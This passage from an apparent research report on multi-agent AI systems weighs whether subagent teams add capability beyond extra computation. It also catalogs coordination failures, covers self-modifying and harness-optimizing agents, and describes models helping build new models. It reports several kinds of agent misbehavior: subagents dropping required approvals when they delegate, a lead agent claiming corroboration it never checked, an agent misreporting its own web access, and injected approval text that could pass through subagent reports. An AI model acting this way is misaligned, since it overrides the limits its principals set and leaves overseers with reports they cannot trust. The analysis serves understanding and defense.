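where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. Anyone who has *C* could write the messages *M* and then do whatever the team does with them, so the lowest possible error rate with *C* is at least as low as with *M*.

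The tests used questions that require several linked facts, three families of models, five team designs and a cap on total reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. Teams led only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning.

In practice, agents can also lose a lot of information when they communicate through messages. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the relevant facts divided among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and those running other models only 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

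However, the inequality assumes that the single agent already has *C*. When the box company asks for a comparison of twelve suppliers, the price lists are not in any agent's context until an agent finds and reads them. A single agent would have to read them all, fit them into one context window and still use them well. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools, so their result applies more to reasoning about a question than to gathering information.

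*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four team designs, all using tools. It covered six benchmarks and up to nine models, for a total of 260 configurations. A team and a single agent had the same maximum number of iterations in total, so each team member had fewer than an agent working alone. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's average score.

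| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching for information | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
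| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can follow regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effects on operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide usefully. In Kim and colleagues' example, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its limited budget on messages. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance when a single agent already scored above about 45%.

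The average change across all the teams was −0.3%, close to the zero that the deflationary reading predicts. But if only the amount of computation mattered, the same budget should not have helped so much on one task and hurt so much on another.

However, two details favor the view that fan-out adds only computation. The worst design on Finance Agent still gained 57%, even though its agents never communicated and the harness simply joined their answers together, so most of the improvement there did not depend on coordination. The budgets were also less equal than they sound, since the researchers estimate that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent.

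In both studies, the researchers chose the team designs. A lead agent that decides for itself could avoid some of the losses by not delegating. *Do More Agents Help?* (Tao Lin, 2026) gives some indirect evidence for this. With GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks, at most one of six multi-agent systems beat a comparable single agent, and the other five trailed by 2.6 to 11.3 points. In a separate test on GAIA, a workflow generated at runtime, similar to those in Claude Code, scored 66.7%. The best system that didn't use Claude had a fixed workflow and scored over 20 points lower, though part of the difference may be due to the model.

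Teams have a clearer advantage in speed when the work can be divided. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on sets of twenty programming subtasks. With perfect coordination, five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can run in parallel, and 1.2 times as fast if only 20% can. In practice, teams were about 2.2 times as fast on the highly parallel sets and gained almost nothing on the highly sequential ones. But speed alone doesn't count against the deflationary reading, since a faster computer also saves time.

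### Do separate contexts explain the gains?

Cursor's Lin offers a rival explanation, that separate contexts matter more than parallel work. If this is correct, a team should help even on moderately sized tasks and when its members work one after another. Cursor's SQLite experiment shows at least that having many agents is not enough. With the same model and time limit, the newer swarm passed 80% of a hidden set of tests in four hours, while the older one ran into so much trouble that Cursor paused it before the second hour. Both swarms had separate contexts, so the difference must come from how they coordinated.

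Tran and Kiela tested the role of context more directly by replacing a share of its tokens with random ones and comparing a single agent with a team whose members worked in sequence. The single agent did better with 30% of the tokens replaced, but the team did clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. So a team seems to help when a single agent can no longer tell useful text from misleading text, and a longer context alone may not be enough to cause that confusion.

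Moonshot's results for Kimi K2.5 also fit Lin's explanation, since a single agent that could discard its history came close to the swarm on BrowseComp. But that agent managed its context without subagents, so Lin's explanation changes the deflationary reading less than it first appears to. On this account, subagents are a way to use more tokens and keep them organized, and neither requires a second agent in any interesting sense.

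### Can a team do what repeated attempts cannot?

Agents that share discoveries while they work are harder to explain as extra computation alone. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared *k* communicating agents with the best of *k* independent ones. The communicating agents were identical and had no leader. They posted findings, failures and scores in shared files, and were told to try different approaches and adopt another agent's method only if it was clearly better.

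The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely completes any of them. Newer models complete many of the games alone, which would have left less room for a team to help. On one game, a single agent succeeded 9.4% of the time. At least one of three independent attempts succeeded about 26% of the time, as that rate predicts, while three communicating agents succeeded 90% of the time.

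On another game, LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 attempts, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of their 20 attempts. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference. Sixty-four failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6% at 95% confidence, and five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success only about 21% of the time. Giving a single agent five times as many moves did not help much.

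Over all 25 games, teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens, but this does not explain the difference, because matching their score took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times their tokens.

Park and colleagues could trace how agents built on each other's work when writing a program to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its own version was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version without looking at the first agent's code, and later made it try every rotation. A third then counted the walls of the box as occupied squares. The team reached a score of 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents reached 0.883. There were 20 teams of three, so the teams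 and the single agents had the same total number of agent-hours.

These gains have limits. When each member of a team of five got only a fifth of the usual moves, the team did worse than a single agent with all of them. Communication also gave no advantage over independent attempts on Terminal-Bench, where agents often can't tell whether a partial solution is better than the previous one.

Web research has the same difficulty, because no automatic test shows whether an answer is right. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web research system in which a lead agent creates tasks for up to 16 subagents and decides, for each task, whether the subagent may read a shared board or only post to it. This keeps an early wrong answer from influencing every subagent. On BrowseComp-Plus, the system answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for a majority vote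 among independent agents using the same model and token budget. It also answered some questions that none of twenty independent runs got right, so a vote among those runs could not have produced the correct answers.

Part of this advantage came from human design. Without the restrictions on reading and the developers' system of checks, accuracy fell by 8.1 points, though it stayed well above the vote's. Running the team several times also helped. A majority vote over three runs without the checks scored 79.9% and used about 30% fewer tokens than one run of the full system.

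*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a similar result from a physics search. Communicating agents outperformed isolated ones with the same instructions, quota and tools, partly by combining and extending each other's findings. But adding agents did not always help. On one of the two physical models searched, the best score rose from 7.06 with five agents to 10.56 with 18, but only to 10.76 with 48. On the other, five agents did slightly better than 48.

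Anthropic's largest comparison is more dramatic but harder to interpret. In August 2026 the company reported that 45 coordinating agents running Claude Mythos Preview had found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while independent agents had found 21. The coordinating agents used 27 million tokens, and the independent agents used 6.5 million. Anthropic had also told the independent agents to focus on each project's core code, while the coordinating agents could look anywhere. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code. Within it, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

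Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the coordinating agents missed nine that the independent ones found. The coordinating agents had built their own tools and, without being told to, specialized in different types of flaw. But they were also free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this freedom from that of coordination.

### What would count as more agency?

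Agency here means pursuing a goal over time by choosing actions, and a higher score does not by itself show more of it. Adding instances could increase agency in at least four ways. The system might pursue a goal for longer, have a wider range of actions, continue when one of its instances stops, or pursue a goal that none of its instances has. In each case, if a single agent with the same resources could do as much, fan-out has added only computation.

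Fan-out mostly doesn't let a system pursue a goal for longer than a single agent could. Course slides from UT Austin summarize an Anthropic project in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The project took about 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system. No context window could hold two weeks of work, but the agents averaged 125 sessions each, so each agent's part must itself have been a long series of restarts. One agent could presumably pursue the same goal in the same way, only more slowly. In Park and colleagues' longer packing runs, single agents could also work for up to 72 hours. They stopped improving before the teams did, which shows that the teams used the time better but not that the teams could pursue the goal for longer.

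The range of actions usually stays the same, as in OpenAI's interface, or shrinks, as with Claude Code's read-only roles. A team adds the ability to act in several places at once. Twelve subagents could ask twelve suppliers for quotes in the same minute, which matters if prices change quickly, but a single agent could also send all twelve requests.

Persistence is a better candidate for something that extra reasoning can't provide. When a single agent stops, so does its pursuit of the goal. In Park and colleagues' games, an agent that used up its moves had to stop, but the others continued and could still read what it had posted. Agents working independently can also continue after one stops, but they can't use what it learned. Park and colleagues did not measure how much persistence contributed to the teams' success. One could test this directly by stopping agents at random and measuring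 how much progress the others preserve.

Teams with a lead agent are less robust in this respect. They can replace a subagent, but if the lead stops, no agent is left to merge the reports. Mieczkowski and colleagues also point out that one slow member can hold up a centrally managed team, whereas agents that choose their own tasks can work around it. Even in a team without a lead, all the agents can get stuck at once. At one stage of the compiler project, all 16 agents were trying to get Linux to work and hit the same obstacle. Extra agents made no difference until a change to the harness gave them a different problem. A person can also still stop every agent the harness runs by shutting it down.

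These comparisons cannot settle whether a team could have a goal that none of its members has. The researchers gave the teams their goals and scored only progress toward them, so any other goal could have shown up only as a lower score. Groups of agents sometimes behave in unplanned ways that single agents do not, but this is not enough to show that a group has a goal. Stronger evidence would be a group that kept steering toward the same outcome after researchers had replaced its members one by one, even though no member's instructions, old or new, mentioned that outcome.

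## What goes wrong when a model divides work and merges the results?

Mistakes in a multi-agent run are often hard to notice. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing such systems, runs that went wrong often finished without an error message. In a comparison of twelve box suppliers, for example, one wrong price looks like the eleven correct ones. The mistake might come from the lead agent's task description, the subagent's search or the way the lead agent merged the reports.

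### A catalog of failures from 2025

Researchers still sort these mistakes with a catalog made for older models. It comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which collected records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems, most of them using GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts studied about 150 of the records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 types of failure in three categories. A language model then labeled the failures in the full set.

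| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

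People designed the roles and workflows in several of these systems. ChatDev, for example, simulates a software company with a chief executive and other staff. A lead agent that invents the roles at runtime can make design mistakes too.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, found that the most common failures were ignoring another agent's input and checking results incorrectly. Ignored input made up only 1.9% of the failures in the 2025 catalog. These figures cover only failed runs, so one type of failure can make up a larger share simply because others have become rarer.

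The exact percentages also depend on who does the labeling. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently judged which agent had caused each failure and at which step. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Language models that judged failures in *MAESTRO* also disagreed with each other, even when they had the same information.

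### Dividing the task

Vague task descriptions led Anthropic's early research subagents to duplicate each other's work. Even a clear description can leave out something important. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with recent models in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each agent had private files and worked for a different person or organization, though in many scenarios the agents shared a goal. When agents delegated, they frequently dropped or changed limits such as a price ceiling or a required approval. If the box company wants to approve every order and the lead agent doesn't mention this, a subagent negotiating with a supplier might accept an offer without asking.

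Lead agents also failed to ask for things they needed. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent was much more likely to contact the others if its instructions named the agent that had the missing documents. One lead agent on an antitrust case listed an expert report as "not provided" without ever asking for it, although another agent had it.

Two planners can unknowingly build the same component in different ways. Lin calls this split-brain design, and it left Cursor's older swarm with three separate SQL packages. Running Grok 4.5, that swarm saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the newer one. Many of these changes were wasted because they conflicted with each other more than 70,000 times. One file had 7,771 conflicts and 1,173 agents working on it, while the worst file in the newer swarm had 47 conflicts.

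Duplicated work can remain in a program that passes every test. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both swarms eventually passed the whole test suite, but the older swarm's database engine had 64,305 lines of code and the newer one's had 9,908. Anyone using the older swarm's engine would have to maintain about 54,000 extra lines.

Planners that have information about each other can also repeatedly change the same files to fit conflicting designs. Software for merging files can't resolve this, because the conflict is about what the program should look like.

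### Cognition's case against multi-agent systems

Subagents can produce incompatible work even when each does its own task well. This problem is central to *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a 2025 essay by Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Antonelli (2025) quotes the essay's two principles in *Context Engineering*. The first is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the record of everything an agent has seen and done. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

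Yan's example is a copy of the phone game Flappy Bird, with the work split between two subagents. One might draw the scenery in blocky pixels while the other draws a smooth cartoon bird. Both have followed their instructions, but the parts don't match. Floyd notes in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that giving both subagents the full task doesn't fully solve the problem. It prevents some misunderstandings, but neither subagent can see what the other decides while they work. Parallel subagents can therefore still clash in style, rely on different programming interfaces or write the same code twice, as jxnl.co's *Why Cognition Does Not Use Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains. Yan concluded that in 2025, collaboration between several agents produced only "fragile systems".

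The problem is worse when the parts have to fit together closely. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* argues that tasks that mainly involve reading are easier to divide than tasks that mainly involve writing. For example, subagents that read different suppliers' price lists can't break each other's work, although one may include delivery in the price and another may not.

Sharing full traces can also fill the lead agent's context with the clutter that delegating is meant to avoid. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes a programming session with three subagents in which the lead agent suggested checking on their progress. The tool it used put one subagent's entire record, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the lead agent's context.

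In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced a follow-up essay in which Yan accepts a narrower class of multi-agent systems, where only one agent makes changes and the others contribute ideas or criticism. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production Code Generation and Review at Scale* (2026) lists three arrangements that Cognition uses: a separate agent that reviews code, a cheap model that can consult an expensive one, and a manager that coordinates other agents on larger tasks.

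The third arrangement follows Yan's rule only loosely, since the managed Devins work in parallel. But each has its own virtual machine and a limited, well-defined part of the task. According to Cognition's product notes, the lead Devin can also send them corrections while they work and read their full traces. This partly satisfies Yan's first principle, because the lead can see everything its subagents did, even if they can't see each other's work.

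### Many agents on one project

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of how well larger groups of agents can write code together. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents contributed by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only after someone merges them into the main version.

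The share of pull requests that were merged fell as the swarms grew, most steeply with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because they kept to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while working on files that others had written.

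All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and very steep learning curves, so a high merge rate did not mean a good product. Anthropic also tried telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one agent as chief executive to assign the work. Neither made the agents coordinate much better.

### Merging the reports

A lead agent that merges reports has to decide which ones to believe. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against its source, although agents sometimes repeated calculations. One lead agent relied on web text that another agent had quoted and wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages itself. In another run, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, though it could have fetched pages with a script. When the other agents believe a report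 like this, they don't try to get access themselves.

Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before the other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. The researchers partly automated the labeling of runs, so they may have missed some exceptions.

Anthropic tested whether models can spot an unreliable source. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. When the rate of lying was higher, Mythos 5 still got about 85% of its decisions right, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

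Agents can also fail to pass on useful facts. In one run that Cemri and colleagues studied, a supervisor told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read in the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the login kept failing.

In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote. The facts that all four agents know favor the worse option, and only one agent knows each fact that favors the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 usually chose the better option, but groups running the other models chose it at most 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Some agents never mentioned the facts that only they knew, and others didn't insist on them once the group had started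 to agree.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar mistakes in systems that estimate probabilities. In one case, agents criticized each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

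Making agents more skeptical would not solve both problems. A skeptical lead agent is less likely to accept a false price, but more likely to dismiss the one subagent that has discovered the cheapest supplier is about to close.

### Why copies of one model make poor checks

When a lead agent has several subagents check the same report, they tend to overlook the same things if they all run on the same model. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to work together but each build something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, though they could have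 warned each other.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each checker misses a share *q* of all errors, and a share *s* of all errors lies in a blind spot common to every copy of the model. If the copies' other misses are independent, the share of errors that all *k* checkers miss is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*q* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each checker misses 20% of errors (*q* = 20%) and they have no common blind spot, three checkers together miss only 0.8%. If half of each checker's misses come from a common blind spot (*s* = 10%), the three together miss 10.1%, and adding more copies can't bring this below 10%.

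Agents vary more when they have different information. Cursor gave some reviewing agents the worker's full transcript, others only the finished work and others only the codebase. It also tried running reviewers on different models. No single type of reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more. Lin suspects that combining them contributed a lot to the quality of the newer swarm, though Cursor did not measure the effect separately.

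Sharing full traces, as Yan advises, helps agents that build parts of the same product make compatible choices. But a reviewer is more useful if it doesn't start from the builder's assumptions.

### What helps

Reviewers also need to check whether the result meets the overall goal of the task. When Cemri and colleagues studied ChatDev, its review stage approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. When they added a check against the overall goal, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points with the same model. Software Mansion's *Going 10x* recommends running the reviewer in a separate context and telling it to assume that the change is wrong. When the developers of the software project Bun rewrote it in another programming language, they used several such reviewers for each agent that wrote code.

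ZenML reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs per pull request, 58% of them severe. These figures suggest that a separate reviewer is worthwhile, but they don't show how many bugs it misses.

Checks that the harness enforces are more dependable than checks left to the agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents verified each other's work only when the system's rules forced them to. In one run, an automatic comparison rejected the first attempt because two sets of numbers differed by as much as 13.76.

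A shared contract, which is a written agreement on anything the separate parts have in common, can prevent some conflicts. For the supplier comparison, it might require every price to be per thousand boxes, before tax and including delivery. Cursor's shared design documents do the same for code, and the compiler checks that each reference to a document is valid. The newer swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours, although Cursor had changed several other things too.

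Cursor added its neutral merging agent because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. But an earlier swarm had a merging agent that created more bottlenecks than it removed, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

Claude Code labels subagents' reports as carrying no authority from the user. If a report repeats the sentence "the customer has approved this order" from a supplier's website, Claude should not treat it as approval. If Claude is fooled anyway, any tool call it makes still has to pass the usual permission checks. Anthropic cautions that scanning reports does not replace restricting what a subagent can reach. The label does not help catch a subagent's honest mistakes, such as a misread price.

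The simplest remedy is often to use fewer subagents. An Anthropic guide, summarized on the site gu-log, lists three situations where several agents do better than one: when side tasks would clutter the main context, when work can run in parallel, and when parts of it need specialization. Otherwise a single agent can do the work in its own loop, without writing task descriptions or merging reports.

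## Can AI systems build and reconfigure other AI systems?

A subagent that looks up one supplier's prices normally leaves behind only its report. Models can also make things that outlast the task, such as a role definition, a workflow, a new harness or, with a lot of human help, another model. People may reuse these months later for work nobody anticipated, so testing them first matters more.

### A role that stays

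In Claude Code, a user can describe a subagent in ordinary language and ask Claude to write the file that defines it. The box company might ask for a price checker that can read web pages but can't change files, and runs on a cheap model. Claude writes the whole file, including the instructions, and can then delegate to the price checker in later sessions.

Anthropic tells users to open the file and check that it matches their request. But Claude Code usually detects a new or edited file within seconds and uses it the next time it delegates a task, so the price checker may start work before anyone has read its instructions.

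The file's location determines whether a new role applies to one project, where colleagues can share it, or to all of one user's projects. A new role named Explore replaces the built-in role of that name. If two files in the same folder define roles with the same name, Claude Code loads only one, depending on the order in which the computer reads them. An old version of a role could therefore stay in use after someone adds a better one.

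### Searching for better designs

A user who asks for a price checker gets one design and has to judge it alone. Researchers have automated the judging too, by letting a model write many designs and testing each one. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced an early version of this method. A model that they call the meta agent writes each design as a computer program:

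1. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores. The archive can start with a few designs by people.
2. It describes a new idea, writes the code and revises its work twice, partly to make sure that the idea is new.
3. Ordinary software tests the design on sample problems. If the code fails, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to fix it.
4. The design and its score go into the archive, and the process starts again.

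After 30 rounds, the best design scored 53.4% on a set of math problems, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven human designs. On reading comprehension, it scored 79.4 out of 100, compared with 65.8. On science questions and a test covering many subjects, it led by three or four points, which is about the margin of error.

Later designs built on earlier ones. The best design for a set of visual puzzles had several simulated experts criticize an answer before revising it. It combined three ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12.

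The designs were closer to fixed pipelines than to agents in the sense used here, because they answered single questions and their code largely determined the order of the model calls. The meta agent in effect did the job of a pipeline programmer. Hu and colleagues chose the tests and inspected the generated code by hand for harmful behavior.

### Agents that edit their own code

The meta agent improved other programs but never changed itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent modify its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on coding tasks.

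In each round, ordinary software picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. A fixed procedure uses the agent's test results to propose a new feature, and the agent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. This rule helped, because the best agent descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents.

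Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Later versions could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. In a control experiment where the original agent made all the changes but did not benefit from them itself, progress soon slowed.

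Some of the gain was specific to the tasks that guided the search. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of those tasks but only 30.7% of the full set. The improvements still helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent.

This system is only partly "self-improving". The agent changed the code around a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not the model itself. It couldn't change the tests or the rules for picking parent agents. The researchers ran it in isolated environments and did not use the resulting agents for real work.

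Drexler expected AI to improve through development work spread across many systems rather than through self-improvement inside a single opaque agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls somewhere between the two, because its agents modify themselves, but people can read their code and a separate program tests every version.

### Improving the way agents improve

People had designed the procedure for proposing features around coding tasks, and it failed on other kinds of task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the system rewrite this procedure too. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does the task and another that proposes changes and can modify both parts.

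One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Over time, the system built itself a record of every version's scores and a memory for lessons learned. In one memory entry, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was more balanced, and that a new version should combine their strengths. The best versions reached a median accuracy of 71% on new papers, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent designed by people. The starting version scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

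The researchers also tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. They took the part that proposes changes and gave it an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad math problems. They measured

imp@*k* = (score of the best agent found in *k* attempts) − (score of the starting agent).

With 50 attempts, the experienced version achieved a gain of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original version achieved none. But neither version could improve itself during this test. When both could do so over 200 rounds, the system reached 0.64 with its earlier experience and 0.61 without it, not a significant difference. The experience gave the system a head start, but there is little evidence that it led to better agents in the end.

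Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, use a simpler loop, in which Claude Code rewrites the harness around another model. It looks for

best harness = arg max<sub>*H*</sub> E[*r*(*τ*, *x*)],

where *x* is a task, *τ* is the record of what the model does on that task with harness *H*, and *r* is the resulting score. In other words, the best harness is the one with the highest average score.

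Claude Code can read the code, scores and full records of all earlier attempts, and decides which attempts to build on. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. On a text classification test, the best harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much context. When Claude Code could read the full records, the median harness in the search scored 50.0%, compared with 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Adding summaries of the records to the code and scores barely helped.

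Models differ in how well they do this work. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) compares them on the same problems with the same scoring and finds larger differences between the models than between the coding harnesses they run in.

### A program for a single run

These searches finish before anyone uses the result, but a model can also change how it works during a task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while it fixes software. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, goes further and lets the model write its own agent loop.

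In an ordinary agent, the harness controls the loop. In self-programmed execution, the model's entire output is a program, and the harness simply runs it. The program determines which text to keep and when to call the model again:

self-call(*prefix*) = eval(complete(*prefix*)).

Here complete(*prefix*) is the text the model writes after *prefix*, and eval runs that text as a program. In the supplier comparison, the model could write a program that opens a price list, keeps only the price per thousand boxes, and calls the model again with that figure and the names of the remaining suppliers.

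A new program usually begins with a copy of the previous one, which serves as the model's memory of its earlier work. Running the copy could repeat old actions, such as placing the same order twice. O'Connor's programming language, SPELL, prevents this by carrying out only the last action in a program and treating earlier ones as plain text.

O'Connor also defines the difference from an ordinary harness mathematically, by which states the model's output can put the system in next. With an ordinary harness, some states are out of reach whatever the model writes. O'Connor proves that with self-programmed execution, the model can reach every state or an exact equivalent.

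GPT-5.4 had no training in SPELL and had to learn it from the prompt. On SWE-bench Lite at medium effort, it solved 171 of 300 tasks with SPELL and 172 with OpenAI's Codex, and used a third as many tokens with SPELL. On AppWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it did much worse with SPELL, scoring 42% compared with 63% with Codex.

The model made little use of its freedom to organize other instances. O'Connor found no case on the coding benchmarks where it delegated successfully, and telling it to delegate did not help. But it could write programs that organized other instances when a task required them. In all eight trials of one exercise, it ran an auction by asking three other instances for sealed bids. In a harder set of exercises, where subagents worked in the background, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. Moonshot's results with Kimi K2.5 suggest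 that training could make delegation more common.

### Models that help build the next model

All of these systems leave the underlying model unchanged. Creating a new model requires a training run, and AI companies now use models for much of the work around it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to debug the training run, diagnose test results and adapt the harness. The quoted phrase is stronger than the examples support, because in most of them OpenAI's researchers and engineers chose the problem and used the model to help solve it.

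Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models produce most of the code at major AI companies.

Claude is especially good at reaching a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

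In a more open-ended project, agents running Claude studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

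People at Anthropic still choose most of the problems, judge which results to trust and decide when to abandon an approach. To test how well Claude could do this, the company looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them. When the researcher had made a good choice, models suggested a better one only about 20% of the time. Claude can catch some mistakes, but these figures don't show that it has better judgment overall.

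### Specification, testing and release

A component that a model makes fits Drexler's picture of services developing other services well if it has a stated specification, a test and a person who decides to release it. The cases below run roughly from the shortest-lived to the longest-lasting:

| What the model makes or helps make | How long it lasts | Specification | Test before regular use | Release decision |
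|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL program | One run | The user's task | None | None |
| Role in Claude Code | Until someone changes the file | The user's description | Optional | Users can check the file, but it may load first |
| Saved workflow | Until someone deletes it | The user's original request | Its first run | The user chooses to save it |
| Harness found by a search | As long as developers use it | A score to maximize | Benchmark tasks | Developers choose whether to use it |
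| New model | Until the company retires it | The company's aims | The company's evaluations | The company |

New models and harnesses found by a search are closest to Drexler's picture. But the score that guides the search covers only part of what a system should do. Zhang and colleagues warn in their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine that changes that raise a benchmark score could also introduce security flaws. For instance, a search that rewards price checkers only for finding low prices would not penalize one that tells suppliers the company's budget.

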